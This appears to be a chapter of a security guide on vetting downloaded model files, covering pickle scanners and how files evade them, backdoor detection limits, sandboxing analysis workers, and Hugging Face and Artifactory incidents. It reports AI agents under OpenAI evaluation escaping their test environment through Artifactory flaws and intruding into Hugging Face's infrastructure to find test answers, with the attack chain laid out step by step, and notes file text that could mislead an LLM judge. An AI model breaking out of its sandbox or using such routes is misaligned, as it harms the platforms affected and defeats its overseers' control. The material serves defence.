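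Some functions are useful to both attackers and ordinary models. One is Python's built-in `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Most of the 21 files that the Hub wrongly labelled "unsafe" were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, which call `getattr` while rebuilding themselves. A scanner that checks only function names must either flag these models or miss attacks that use `getattr`. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog built its tool to reduce false alarms, since code inside model weights is not always malicious.

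### How malicious files get past static scanners

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for gaps in static scanning. They tested PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and two online services on the Hub, one run by Hugging Face and one by Protect AI. The gaps had three causes:

- **Packaging.** Machine-learning frameworks accept pickle data inside various archives and compressed files. The researchers found 22 routes by which five frameworks reach such data and put an obvious attack in each. All four scanners missed 19 of them, because they never located the pickle data.
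- **Crashes.** Nine kinds of irregular file made scanning code stop with an error. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners.
- **Unlisted functions.** The researchers found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed between 98% and 100%.

These rates describe files built to evade scanners, so they are weak evidence of how well the tools catch a careless attacker's files. Liu and colleagues checked the 100 most downloaded models on the Hub in December 2025 and found no sign of these techniques. Protect AI has since updated its service and paid the team $12,000. The developers of Keras closed one of the loading routes. NVIDIA closed another but postponed work on a third for a year because it could not fix the problem without making its software unusable.

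Qin and colleagues later found another gap. Pickle files can refer to a function indirectly, through a table that the file itself can change. ModelScan read both of the researchers' test files to the end and passed them. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it didn't recognise the import that changes the table.

One response is to drop the lists. The researchers behind *SafePickle* (2026) trained a machine-learning classifier on pickle files, and report that it was the only method in their comparison to process and detect Liu's evasive samples. Another is to look at how a file uses each function, which is what Qin's scanner, DITTO, does:

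1. It has the machine-learning framework open the file in the usual way, so it finds the pickle data wherever the framework would.
2. It intercepts the data before anything runs and simulates the instructions. Where the file would import, call or change something risky, DITTO only records the step.
3. It discards routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. It gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

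DITTO, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, caught all 92 malicious files in the researchers' test set and raised an average of 7 false alarms on 959 harmless ones. It took about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with roughly 0.2 seconds for the older scanners.

The language model that acts as the judge is also the scanner's weak point. When the researchers used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge instead, the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though all 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs, the judge's verdict contradicted its explanation. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the judge. The researchers tried this once and it failed, but one attempt is very little evidence.

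### Loading the file under observation

*Dynamic* analysis loads the file and records what happens. The 2026 study by Digregorio and colleagues relies on the observation that harmless models behave very similarly. Loading a PyTorch model means reading certain files and setting aside memory, whatever the model is for. It doesn't normally involve contacting a server or starting another program.

The researchers' tool, RE-MOAT, loads a file in a container, records its system calls, and flags any that don't match a list of expected actions for that framework and stage of use. The researchers built these lists by observing 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from the Hub, and checked each new entry by hand. No list needed more than 21 entries.

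In a test of how it coped with new attacks, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration exploits without having any rules about them. The next test began with 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from the Hub. About 12% needed software that the test machine didn't have, which left 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of these, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and some opened a connection that would let an attacker control the machine.

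Nobody inspected the other 77,951 files, so the study can't show how many malicious ones the tool missed. This large test also covered only loading, so a file whose malicious code runs only when the model answers its first question would have passed.

A smaller comparison used 334 files from earlier research, 80 of them labelled "malicious". RE-MOAT missed 21 of those 80, or 26.2%. The researchers argue that the 21 were not malicious, since most only print a message, and under their own labels the tool missed none. Their argument is reasonable for a study of harm to the host machine, but the older labels are probably better for an intake gate. Loading weights doesn't require printing a message, so the gate should reject a file that contains such a command even if the command is harmless.

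Dynamic analysis also fails if the attack doesn't happen during the observation. The payload that Trail of Bits attached to GPT-2-XL checked the time zone before acting, so an analysis machine set to another zone might not trigger it. Even when it acts, that payload only changes numbers in memory, which may not require an unusual system call. RE-MOAT has no defence against files that detect they are under observation, although the researchers know of no such model in circulation. Because dynamic analysis runs hostile code, the analysis machine needs strong isolation.

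### Why the published error rates disagree

The table shows the share of malicious files each tool missed and the share of harmless files it flagged. The 334-file comparison uses the older labels.

| Test | Tool | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 133 misused functions | PickleScan 0.0.26 | 98% | Not measured |
| Same | ModelScan 0.8.5 | 100% | Not measured |
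| Qin and colleagues, 1,051 files | PickleScan, latest version | 0% | 28.7% |
| Same | ModelScan, latest version | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Same | Fickling, latest version | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| Same | DITTO | 0% | 0.7% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, 334 files | ModelScan 0.8.7 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Same | Fickling 0.1.7 | 0% | 37.8% |
| Same | RE-MOAT | 26.2% | 0% |

PickleScan's results range from almost useless on malicious files designed to evade it to perfect on those that weren't. Fickling's false alarm rate varies just as much. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that the tool caught every malicious file and flagged only about 1% of harmless ones.

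The results most likely differ because the researchers ran Fickling in different modes. Trail of Bits tested an allowlist written for machine-learning libraries. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist that permits only a few built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, and almost every real model needs more than that. The test files differed too. Trail of Bits made its malicious files by inserting payloads into harmless ones, so its test doesn't show how well Fickling detects files written to evade it. About three quarters of the harmless files in Qin and colleagues' set were ones that the Hub had either failed to scan or wrongly called unsafe, so the set is harder for list-based scanners than a random sample would be.

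Qin's figures also leave out files that a scanner couldn't process. ModelScan finished only 833 of the 1,051 files. Its 8.4% miss rate corresponds to 7 of 83 malicious files, so it produced no result for the other 9. With the same scanner, a gate that fails closed, blocking any file without a result, would have admitted 7 of the 92 malicious files, while one that lets those files through would have admitted 16.

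An organisation choosing a scanner would learn more from running it in the intended mode on a few hundred models its staff have already requested than from a single published rate.

### Ten malicious files in 10,000

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose 10,000 files arrive, 10 of them malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of malicious files and flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 malicious files, misses 1, and flags about 100 harmless files.

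Staff therefore have about 109 alarms to examine, and only 9 of them, or 8%, are real. At 15 minutes each, that takes 27 hours. Anyone who has just cleared 20 harmless files in a row will be tempted to rush the next one, and if staff clear malicious files by mistake, the gate as a whole stops less than the 90% that the scanner flags.

The scan is still worth running because it reduces the share of malicious files from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900 among the files that pass.

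Test sets contain so many malicious files that they understate the share of alarms that would be false where such files are rare. In Qin's set, about 9% of files are malicious, and roughly 93% of DITTO's alarms are correct. With 10 malicious files in 10,000, the same scanner would raise 10 true alarms and about 70 false ones, so one alarm in eight would be correct. At the false-alarm rate measured in that study, PickleScan would flag nearly 2,900 harmless files of the same 10,000.

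Malicious files may be even rarer in real collections. RE-MOAT found 23 among 77,974 files, or about 3 in 10,000, though the true number could be higher. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of safe files would raise about 100 false alarms for every 3 malicious files that arrived.

An organisation can reduce false alarms without changing the scanner. If it refuses pickle files whenever the publisher also offers safetensors, far fewer files reach the pickle scanner. It can also record cleared alarms by file digest, so that nobody examines the same harmless file twice.

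### Two scanners with the same list

Adding a second scanner doesn't catch more files if it uses the same list as the first, because both miss the same files. If their mistakes are unrelated and each detects 90% of malicious files, the chance that both miss a given malicious file is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the table, we assume that the gate rejects a file if either scanner flags it.

| Arrangement | Malicious files admitted, out of 10 | False alarms |
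|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 1 | 100 |
| Two scanners with unrelated mistakes | 0.1 | 199 |
| Two scanners, the second catching a fifth of what the first misses | 0.8 | 100 to 200 |
| Two scanners with the same list | 1 | 100 |

Liu's results suggest that real static scanners are near the bottom of the table. PickleScan and ModelScan had the same fault in reading one pickle instruction, so one irregular file could crash both. Of the 133 misused functions, Protect AI's service caught 11%, and the other three scanners caught at most 2% each. Even if no two scanners caught the same function, all four together would have missed about 85%, compared with 89% for the best one alone.

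Scanners' false alarms also overlap. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 of the harmless files that the Hub had marked unsafe. All three were reacting to the same few functions, so their agreement was not strong evidence that the files were unsafe.

Popular tools create the same dependence between organisations. JFrog's *unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan* describes PickleScan as the industry standard and reports three previously unknown flaws in it. A file that exploits such a flaw can pass every gate that relies on PickleScan. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has reason to publicise the flaws. Attackers can also test their files against an open-source scanner, as they can with SecAI's trial run, so a scanner that detects 90% of old attacks may be far less likely to catch a new one.

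A static and a dynamic scanner should make a better pair because they fail for different reasons. The dynamic scanner watches system calls, so a function missing from the static scanner's list doesn't affect it. The static scanner reads the instructions, so it can still see a payload that waits for a particular date. None of these studies measured how many malicious files get past such a pair, and multiplying the two published miss rates may not give an accurate figure. Pairing also doesn't help if an attacker has altered one of the scanners at its source and the gate accepts that scanner's verdict alone.

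### What "verified" can mean

All of these scanners look for code that harms the computer. None of the studies tests whether a tool can find a backdoor (a planted trigger) in the weights, and Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on a model's predictions. Protect AI's database has a category for backdoors, but Nguyen and colleagues describe it as covering hidden changes to a model's architecture. A trigger trained into the weights adds no operation to the architecture and no function to the file, so these scanners have nothing to detect.

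Testing for such triggers is less mature than scanning for code. Researchers can compare a model with a trusted version, look for unusual patterns in its weights, or search for short inputs that suddenly change its answers. Each method depends on a guess about what the attacker did. Finding a trigger is strong evidence against a model, but finding none only rules out the kinds the method can detect.

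Behavioural tests on ordinary prompts can show that a model rarely misbehaves, but not that it never does. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all look normal is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5%, p is roughly 3/n. So 1,000 normal answers justify 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of similar prompts. Such tests help find common faults, but an attacker picks a trigger because it almost never occurs in ordinary prompts. A phrase that turns up once in a billion prompts would almost certainly not appear in the test, yet the attacker can type it whenever they like.

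The label "verified" is therefore misleading unless the model's record states what was checked and what remains unknown. The example model's record would include the digests, the scanner's version and the list the scanner used. It would also state that a trial load produced no unexpected system calls, that the model passed a particular set of behavioural tests, and that nobody has ruled out a backdoor. That might be enough for a help desk system that can only draft replies for staff. A service that can issue refunds on its own probably needs limits on what the model can do, because scanning at the gate cannot establish how the model will behave.

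The scan record also needs a date, because scanners improve. Researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras's safe mode in early 2025. Protect AI added a rule for it, but according to Digregorio and colleagues, other scanners on the Hub still missed files that exploited it weeks later. A model that passed before the new rule keeps its approval until somebody scans it again, so the verified store needs rescanning whenever the scanners' rules change.

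## Isolating the tools that open untrusted files: Hugging Face, 2024 to 2026

The tools that scan, convert, preview and test models have to open every file that arrives, including hostile ones. They are the most exposed part of intake because outsiders choose their input, and the tools usually process it before any person has looked at it. Each extra scanner also gives attackers another parser to target. Liu and colleagues only made scanners crash, but a file that can crash a parser can sometimes let an attacker take control of it.

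The tools also often have access that would be useful to an attacker. A scanner may be able to read everything in quarantine, and a converter needs permission to save its results. Engineers know that build systems run code, so they run them on restricted machines with few permissions. Data pipelines often run code too, but cloudmagazin (2026) points out that companies regard them as mere data processing and so don't apply the same controls.

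Hugging Face is the best documented example. Between February 2024 and July 2026, outsiders ran code in several of its services that process users' files. Two security firms did so in 2024 and reported what they found, while the 2026 case was a real intrusion.

### An uploaded model on the inference service

Hugging Face lets visitors try a model in the browser, so the company loads the model on its own machines. In April 2024 the cloud security firm Wiz described how its researchers had abused this service. They copied GPT-2, added code to its pickle file, uploaded the result as a private model and sent it a question. When the service loaded the file, the code ran. The service would run a model even if Hugging Face's scanners had labelled it dangerous.

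The code ran in a container on a *cluster*, a group of machines, called *nodes*, that share the work of running containers. From inside the container, the researchers queried the cloud's *metadata service*, an internal address where a cloud machine can look up facts about itself, including temporary credentials. This gave them the node's credentials, which they used to list the cluster's containers and read some of its secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models.

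Wiz also found a weakness in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts users' applications. The running applications were well confined, but the step that built them was less so. The researchers could use the build step to reach an internal store of container images that served many customers, and they had permission to overwrite any image in it.

Wiz advised Hugging Face to block containers from reaching the metadata service and to require a login even for internal stores. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all issues related to the exploit and had further separated the areas where models run. It continued to allow pickle files because many users depend on them, but warned that it might drop support later.

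### The converter and its bot

The other 2024 finding concerned the public service that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public model. The service would load its pickle file, save a safetensors version, and use an account called SFconvertbot to propose adding it to the model's repository. The repository's owner then decided whether to accept.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the service loaded pickle files without restrictions. A year earlier, Trail of Bits had listed the same weakness in the underlying conversion program. HiddenLayer's researchers submitted a model containing code, which ran on the live service and could contact an outside web address. The bot's access token was in an environment variable in the same container, so an attacker could have read it and sent it out.

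With that token, an attacker could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in the name of an official Hugging Face bot. Owners tended to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes, and one of the Google models had almost 4 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer didn't take the token and found no sign that anyone had tampered with that Google model.

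Two details of the converter matter for the design of an analysis worker. First, its safety check rejected any conversion that changed the file's size by more than 1%, but the check ran in the same program that had just loaded the hostile file, and HiddenLayer's code switched it off. Second, the service didn't appear to restart between jobs. In a copy of the environment that the researchers built for testing, changes made by one user were still there after the page reloaded. On the live service, one hostile model could therefore have altered every model converted after it.

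Hugging Face ran the converter in a sandbox, which seems to have protected the company's own systems reasonably well. It didn't protect the token, which was inside the sandbox where the attacker could reach it. HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards. HiddenLayer's article doesn't describe a fix, and Hugging Face's reply to Wiz two months later doesn't mention the converter.

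### The intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset, which ran code on a worker that processes datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged that AI agents it was evaluating were responsible. The same events involved flaws in a package store, which the next section covers.

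Hugging Face followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent the first part of that time on other organisations' machines. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates their entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. The company cut off their access on 13 July, about two and a half days later.

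Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The ones that worked inside Hugging Face form a fairly short chain, which Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* summarises from the company's account:

1. The malicious dataset made the worker read its own local files as if they were data and return the contents. These included the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held secrets and tokens.
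2. A second flaw in the same loading program let the agents run code on the worker, a container in a production cluster.
3. They queried the metadata service and obtained the node's credentials.
4. They started a new container that had full control of the node and could read its disk.
5. They found a credential that worked for everything instead of for one task, and moved into several internal clusters.
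6. They used a stolen key for the company's virtual private network (VPN) to join its internal network.

They also reached the system in which Hugging Face keeps its own source code.

The agents used a feature of the HDF5 data format to obtain secrets before they had run any code on the worker. A company that had banned pickle and publishers' Python files would still have lost secrets it left in the worker's environment.

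Five datasets were the only customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection with the test the agents were taking. The agents also read some operational records about searches on the dataset service. Dubach warns that the figure of five is easy to misread because it doesn't count the internal datasets, credentials and clusters the agents also reached.

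Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened its rules on which containers a cluster will start. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the monitoring system had produced alerts during the attack, but the company failed to raise their priority or connect them. It has since changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

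The route from the worker to the node's credentials resembles the one Wiz had reported two years earlier. Wiz entered through the inference service and the agents entered through dataset processing, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the 2024 repairs failed. It suggests that a protection recommended for one service in 2024 was missing or incomplete in another.

### "No tampering found" and "no write access"

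In its first statement, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it had "verified clean". According to the later timeline, the intrusion affected no public models, datasets, Spaces or packages apart from the five datasets.

These findings describe what the agents did, but what they could have done matters more to anyone judging the platform's design. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the agents gained administrator rights over several internal clusters. An administrator can normally replace any program running in a cluster. The absence of changed models doesn't show whether the agents could have changed a public one. That depends on whether any of those programs, or any of the credentials they held, could write to the storage where the models are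 kept.

The agents' own restraint may be one reason there was no damage. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. On Amazon's cloud, the response to a dry run also shows whether the caller has permission to perform the action. The agents were looking for the answers to a test and had no apparent use for a sabotaged model, but a different intruder with the same access might have wanted one.

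In 2024, Wiz's researchers could have overwritten other customers' container images but did not. An investigator who looked only for altered images would have found nothing wrong.

The strongest evidence that a file hasn't changed is that it matches a digest recorded earlier, in a place the intruder couldn't reach. Logs are weaker evidence because they may be incomplete. Hugging Face describes the 17,600 actions as the ones it was able to recover. A company that downloaded the example model between 11 and 13 July could compare the seven files with digests it had recorded in June or with the publisher's signed manifest. If the publisher first released the model that weekend and didn't sign it, the company would have neither, and would do better to ask the publisher for the digests directly.

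### A disposable machine

It is safest to assume that every file an analysis worker opens will compromise it. The design must then ensure that a compromised worker holds nothing valuable, can't reach anything else and runs only briefly.

The first choice is which kind of sandbox to use. The *kernel*, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.

| Type | What separates hostile code from the host | Main costs |
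|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own kernel, which all its containers share | Very little; starts almost at once |
| Sandboxed container, such as Google's gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, which handles most requests before they reach the host's | Slower when a program reads many files; some software doesn't work |
| Virtual machine | A complete kernel of its own, inside a simulated computer | More memory, a slower start and more images to maintain |
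| Separate physical machine | Only the network and any shared storage | Idle hardware, and a slow reset between jobs |

An ordinary container is a weak barrier because one flaw in the shared kernel can give hostile code control of the host. The 2026 agents may not have needed such a flaw, since they used credentials to start a second container with the node's disk attached. A virtual machine outside the production cluster would probably have stopped them at that step, because it would have had no permission to start containers anywhere. Even with full control of it, the agents would have had only one simulated computer containing a single untrusted dataset, and they would have needed a flaw in the virtualisation software to get further.

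Destroying the worker after each job would have prevented the lasting changes that HiddenLayer demonstrated, since the next model would get a clean converter. It would mostly have delayed the 2026 agents. SC Media's analysis of the files that the agents left on the platform covers more than eight and a half hours. If each worker had run for only 15 minutes, the agents would have repeatedly lost access to it, but they could have submitted the dataset again each time. A program can easily repeat that step, even though a person would find it tedious. Once the agents had moved to other machines, destroying the worker would have made no difference.

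The overhead of disposable machines depends mostly on the number of jobs. If starting a virtual machine and loading the scanners takes one minute, giving each of 10,000 files its own machine adds about 167 hours of machine time. An organisation can reduce this by using one machine per delivery. The example model's seven files would then share a machine, and one hostile file could falsify the results for the other six, but that matters little if the gate accepts or rejects the delivery as a whole. Deliveries from different publishers should never share a machine.

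### No standing credentials

A *standing credential* is a password, key or token that stays valid until somebody cancels it, such as the converter's bot token. In the 2026 incident, the worker's environment contained several secrets, and the agents later used a credential with broad access and a VPN key. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the agents' progress after they could run code to exposed credentials.

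If the worker's environment had been empty, the first step of the intrusion would have been almost harmless, because the agents would have obtained source code but no keys. The later steps might still have succeeded, because the agents could also get credentials from the metadata service.

An analysis worker needs few rights and never has to log in to anything. A separate download service can fetch the model with whatever token the hub requires. The system that starts the virtual machine then attaches the files as a disk and collects a short report from the worker when it finishes. The converter could have worked the same way, with the bot's token kept on another machine that proposed changes only after an independent check.

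Some tools can't work without a login. For these, the organisation can issue a credential that allows one action, such as uploading one report, and expires after a few minutes. Tailscale, the company whose VPN key the agents stole, similarly recommends short-lived identities for programs and safer default settings, which it argues could have reduced the risk. Tailscale sells such features, but its reasoning is sound, since a key that expires in ten minutes is of little use to someone who finds it on the second day.

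This approach requires an extra service to issue the credentials. The service has to be available whenever a worker starts, and it becomes an attractive target for attackers. For a small company with a few deliveries a month, passing files in and out on attached disks is simpler.

### Blocking the metadata service

This measure takes little effort and addresses the third step of the 2026 intrusion, in which the agents expanded their rights from a container to the whole node. Without the node's credentials, they would have had to find another way to start a container with access to the node's disk. They might have succeeded, given how many attempts they could make, but they would have taken longer and triggered more alerts.

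Wiz recommended a setting on Amazon's cloud that limits how many network steps a response from the metadata service can travel, so that it reaches the node but expires before it gets to a container. The setting doesn't protect containers that share the node's network connection. It also doesn't help when the worker is a separate virtual machine, because hostile code in that machine can receive the response directly. In that case the organisation should switch the service off for the machine, or at least give it an identity with no permissions.

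Blocking the service breaks any program that gets its credentials there, often including monitoring tools and start-up scripts. An engineer may need a few days to find these programs. Engineers may be tempted to unblock the service for one awkward tool, which would also give a hostile file in the same worker access to it.

### No egress

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves a system. A compromised worker with its egress blocked can't send out stolen data or fetch further instructions. It also can't connect to internal systems if the block covers private addresses as well as the internet.

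In the 2026 incident, a complete network block would have interrupted the attack soon after the agents ran their first code, because they worked by sending a command, reading its output and choosing the next one. On a worker with no network, they would have had to put all their commands in the dataset in advance and guess what they would find. The block wouldn't have prevented the earlier theft of local files if their contents came back in the worker's normal output. It also wouldn't have made a leaked VPN key useless, since the thief could try the key from another machine.

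Blocking only some connections would have been much less effective. Hugging Face reports that the output of the agents' commands came back through the platform's own API and through datasets the agents controlled. SC Media's researchers found two public repositories that the agents had used this way, and listed 544 objects in them. A firewall rule that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would have let all of this traffic through.

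The same problem affects any list of approved addresses if an attacker can have an account at one of them. For example, if a worker may connect only to a commercial scanning service, hostile code could log in with the attacker's account and upload stolen data. A proxy that accepts only the organisation's own account prevents this, but it has to inspect encrypted traffic.

Without network access, the scanners can't download new rules, so somebody has to rebuild the worker's image, perhaps every night, and test it before use. Cloud scanners won't work at all. Models whose Python code downloads a missing tokenizer will also fail, but that failure is useful at an intake gate because it exposes an unpinned dependency.

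Isolation also makes alarms more reliable. Traffic from an ordinary server is so varied that one strange connection is easy to miss. If an analysis worker should never make a network connection, every attempt is worth investigating. Hugging Face's monitoring had to distinguish the agents' activity from other traffic on a busy production cluster.

### Read-only input

The worker should be able to read the files it examines but not change them. Otherwise a malicious shard could take over the scanner and replace a neighbouring file, or replace itself with a clean copy before a second scanner checks it.

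Read-only input would have done little to stop the 2026 agents, because they got what they needed by reading. If the worker could also write to the store it took datasets from, read-only input would have stopped them from changing other users' data at that stage. It wouldn't have limited them later, when they held stronger credentials.

The simplest way to give the worker read-only access is for the host to attach a snapshot of the quarantine disk with writing switched off. If the worker mounted the disk as read-only itself, an attacker who took over the worker could undo that setting. Converters and scanners that unpack archives also need somewhere to write. For the 16 GB example model, the converter needs at least another 16 GB of temporary disk space, which the organisation erases together with the worker. Limiting the size of that disk protects against a small archive that unpacks into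 an enormous amount of data.

### A narrow result channel

An otherwise sealed worker still has to report its result. For an intake gate, the report can be as small as the 33 bytes described earlier, which hold a digest and a verdict. The promoter ignores any message that isn't exactly the right length or whose verdict isn't one of the permitted values.

The first step of the 2026 intrusion depended on a much wider channel. A dataset previewer has to return part of the data, so it can return a stolen file just as easily. If the channel had carried only verdicts, the agents would have received "accept" or "reject" instead of secrets. Even verdicts leak a little if the person who submits the files can see them. Hostile code could leak one bit of a secret per submission, so a 128-bit key would take at least 128 submissions. This leak hardly matters for a company that downloads models from a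 public hub, because the company doesn't send its verdicts to the publisher.

Besides the verdict, staff need to know which function the scanner found when it rejects a file, and they need the error message when it crashes. The worker can put these details in a longer report, but a hostile file may have determined every word of it. The report might contain a claim that the alarm is a known mistake and the file is safe to approve, or code that runs when someone opens it in a browser. Staff should read it as plain text, in a viewer without access to the promotion system. If they use a language model to summarise such reports, that model shouldn't have permission to approve anything.

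Converters are harder to restrict because they output a whole model. In the example, the output is a 16 GB file, and an attacker who controls the converter can write any weights into it. The organisation can still check the new file's layout on a separate machine, and HiddenLayer's success in disabling the converter's internal check suggests that it should. A layout check won't detect altered weights, so the converter still needs a restricted loader.

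### Trial runs and GPU access

Scanning and converting need no graphics processor. A trial run, in which the worker loads the model and tests its answers, also works without one, but slowly.

For a model like the one in the example, the processor has to read all 16 GB of weights from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A main processor that reads 80 GB per second can therefore produce at most 5 tokens per second, while a GPU that reads 800 GB per second can produce at most 50. These speeds are rough and illustrative, and processing several prompts together would increase both.

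| Test | Tokens, at 200 per answer | Main processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 prompts, as in SecAI's trial run | 8,200 | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1,000 prompts | 200,000 | 11 hours | Just over 1 hour |

A company that tests one model a week can run even the longer test overnight without a GPU, but testing several large models a day requires GPUs, which weaken the sandbox.

The problem is the *driver*, the large and highly privileged program through which other software uses the GPU. With an ordinary container, the driver runs in the host's kernel, so hostile code can send it malformed requests and may exploit a flaw to take control of the host. The alternative is to assign the whole GPU to a virtual machine that runs its own copy of the driver, so an attacker who compromises that copy is still inside the virtual machine. However, nobody else can use the GPU during the test, and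 it may sit idle between tests.

The host also has to reset the GPU after each job, since data from that job may remain in its memory. Hostile code might also alter the card's firmware, which a reset wouldn't repair, so the quarantine GPU shouldn't go back to production work. Renting a GPU by the hour from a cloud provider avoids idle time and saves the company from having to decide what to do with the card, but the company then relies on the provider to clean it properly.

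Whichever arrangement it uses, the organisation can reduce the danger by putting the trial run last. A worker without a GPU first scans the delivery and converts the pickle shards to safetensors. A fresh worker with a GPU then receives only the safetensors files, the checked configuration and the tokenizer, and runs the model with architecture code from a library the organisation already trusts. This second worker never opens the original pickle files or the publisher's Python file, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in the remaining parsers or in the software that runs the model.

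## When the store itself has flaws: Artifactory, 2026

The agents in the July intrusion escaped OpenAI's test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory before they reached Hugging Face, according to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). Artifactory is JFrog's *repository manager*, server software that stores an organisation's packages and models and fetches copies from public sources. Organisations commonly use a repository manager as the boundary between the internet and their own machines. If they also keep their quarantine and verified stores on it, a serious flaw in that one program could break the separation between those stores.

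### Local, remote and virtual repositories

Artifactory keeps files in repositories, which work in different ways:

- A *local* repository holds files that the organisation uploads itself, such as a model it has approved or fine-tuned.
- A *remote* repository is a link to a public source such as Hugging Face. When somebody first requests a file, the server downloads it, passes it on and keeps a copy in a cache for later requests.
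- A *virtual* repository has no files of its own. It presents several local and remote repositories under one address.

This arrangement lets developers who use Bazel, a build tool, get their company's own modules and public ones from a single address, according to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. Artifactory also offers all three types of repository for Hugging Face models.

The single address also hides a file's trust level. When a developer requests the 16 GB example model through a virtual repository, they may get an approved copy if a local repository has one. Otherwise the server fetches the seven files from the Hub and caches them, running only the checks the organisation has added. If the local repository and the Hub both have a file with the same name, the one the developer gets depends on the server's search order. A similar rule in Python's installer caused it to install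 the fake `torchtriton` package.

An organisation can avoid this by giving production services a virtual repository that includes only verified local repositories. A request for an unapproved model then produces an error instead of a download.

### Where all the routes meet

NetSPI, a security firm, quotes JFrog's description of Artifactory as "the single solution for housing and managing all the software artifacts", including AI models. An organisation that follows this description literally keeps its quarantine, verified and production stores as three repositories on one server. The download service, the analysis workers, the promoter, the developers and the production services all connect to that server, which also connects to the internet.

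This can undo some of the isolation described in the previous section. A firewall may block an analysis worker's internet access but let it reach the repository manager, which fetches files from the internet on request. Normally the repository manager contacts only the sources that its administrator has set up. If a flaw lets the requester choose the address, the worker can use the repository manager to reach other places on the internet. A worker that receives its files on an attached disk doesn't need a connection to the repository manager.

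### The fixes of 27 July

JFrog published 13 security advisories for Artifactory on 27 July 2026. Nine cover flaws that JFrog fixed in version 7.161.15, released the same day. The other four cover flaws that it had fixed in earlier versions.

| Class of flaw | Number | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests forged from the server | 3 | Make the server contact addresses it shouldn't and, in two cases, read the replies |
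| Unauthorised writes | 2 | Write files outside the intended folder, or change restricted internal records |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | Gain extra rights, in one case temporary administrator access |
| Unsafe rebuilding of stored objects | 1 | Run code in one of the server's containers |
| Exposed build settings | 1 | Read secrets belonging to another repository's builds |

Artifactory was meant to contain hostile pickle files, but it had a flaw in rebuilding stored objects that is related to the danger in those files.

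JFrog rated five of the nine flaws "high", four "medium" and none "critical". However, it warns in its release notes that an attacker could chain several flaws into a critical attack if Anonymous Access is switched on. This setting lets people use the server without logging in. It is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production.

The Anonymous Access condition is less reassuring about insiders than about strangers. JFrog says an authenticated or low-privileged user can exploit several of the flaws. Anonymous Access may matter because it gives everybody some access. An employee with an ordinary account already has such access, and so does an attacker who has taken over an analysis worker with a login.

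### Eight flaws or nine

The news site BleepingComputer counted eight flaws associated with version 7.161.15 and credited to OpenAI, according to ToolsLib (2026). The figure of nine covers every flaw fixed in that version, whoever found it. Somebody else probably reported the ninth, but JFrog's July advisories don't credit anyone.

OpenAI may have found more than eight. *JFrog Confirms Zero Day Attack Involving OpenAI Models* reports that the record for CVE-2026-65618 also names OpenAI researchers, and that JFrog lists version 7.133.6 as its fix.

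Neither count shows how many flaws the agents used, and OpenAI referred to one unknown flaw in the server while JFrog referred to several. JFrog's account of the incident, updated in August, doesn't identify any of them. When the advisories appeared, JFrog also hadn't disclosed which version OpenAI was running or what access an attacker needed. Without these details, other operators can't search their logs for the same attack, and their only sensible course is to install all the fixes.

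### More flaws in August

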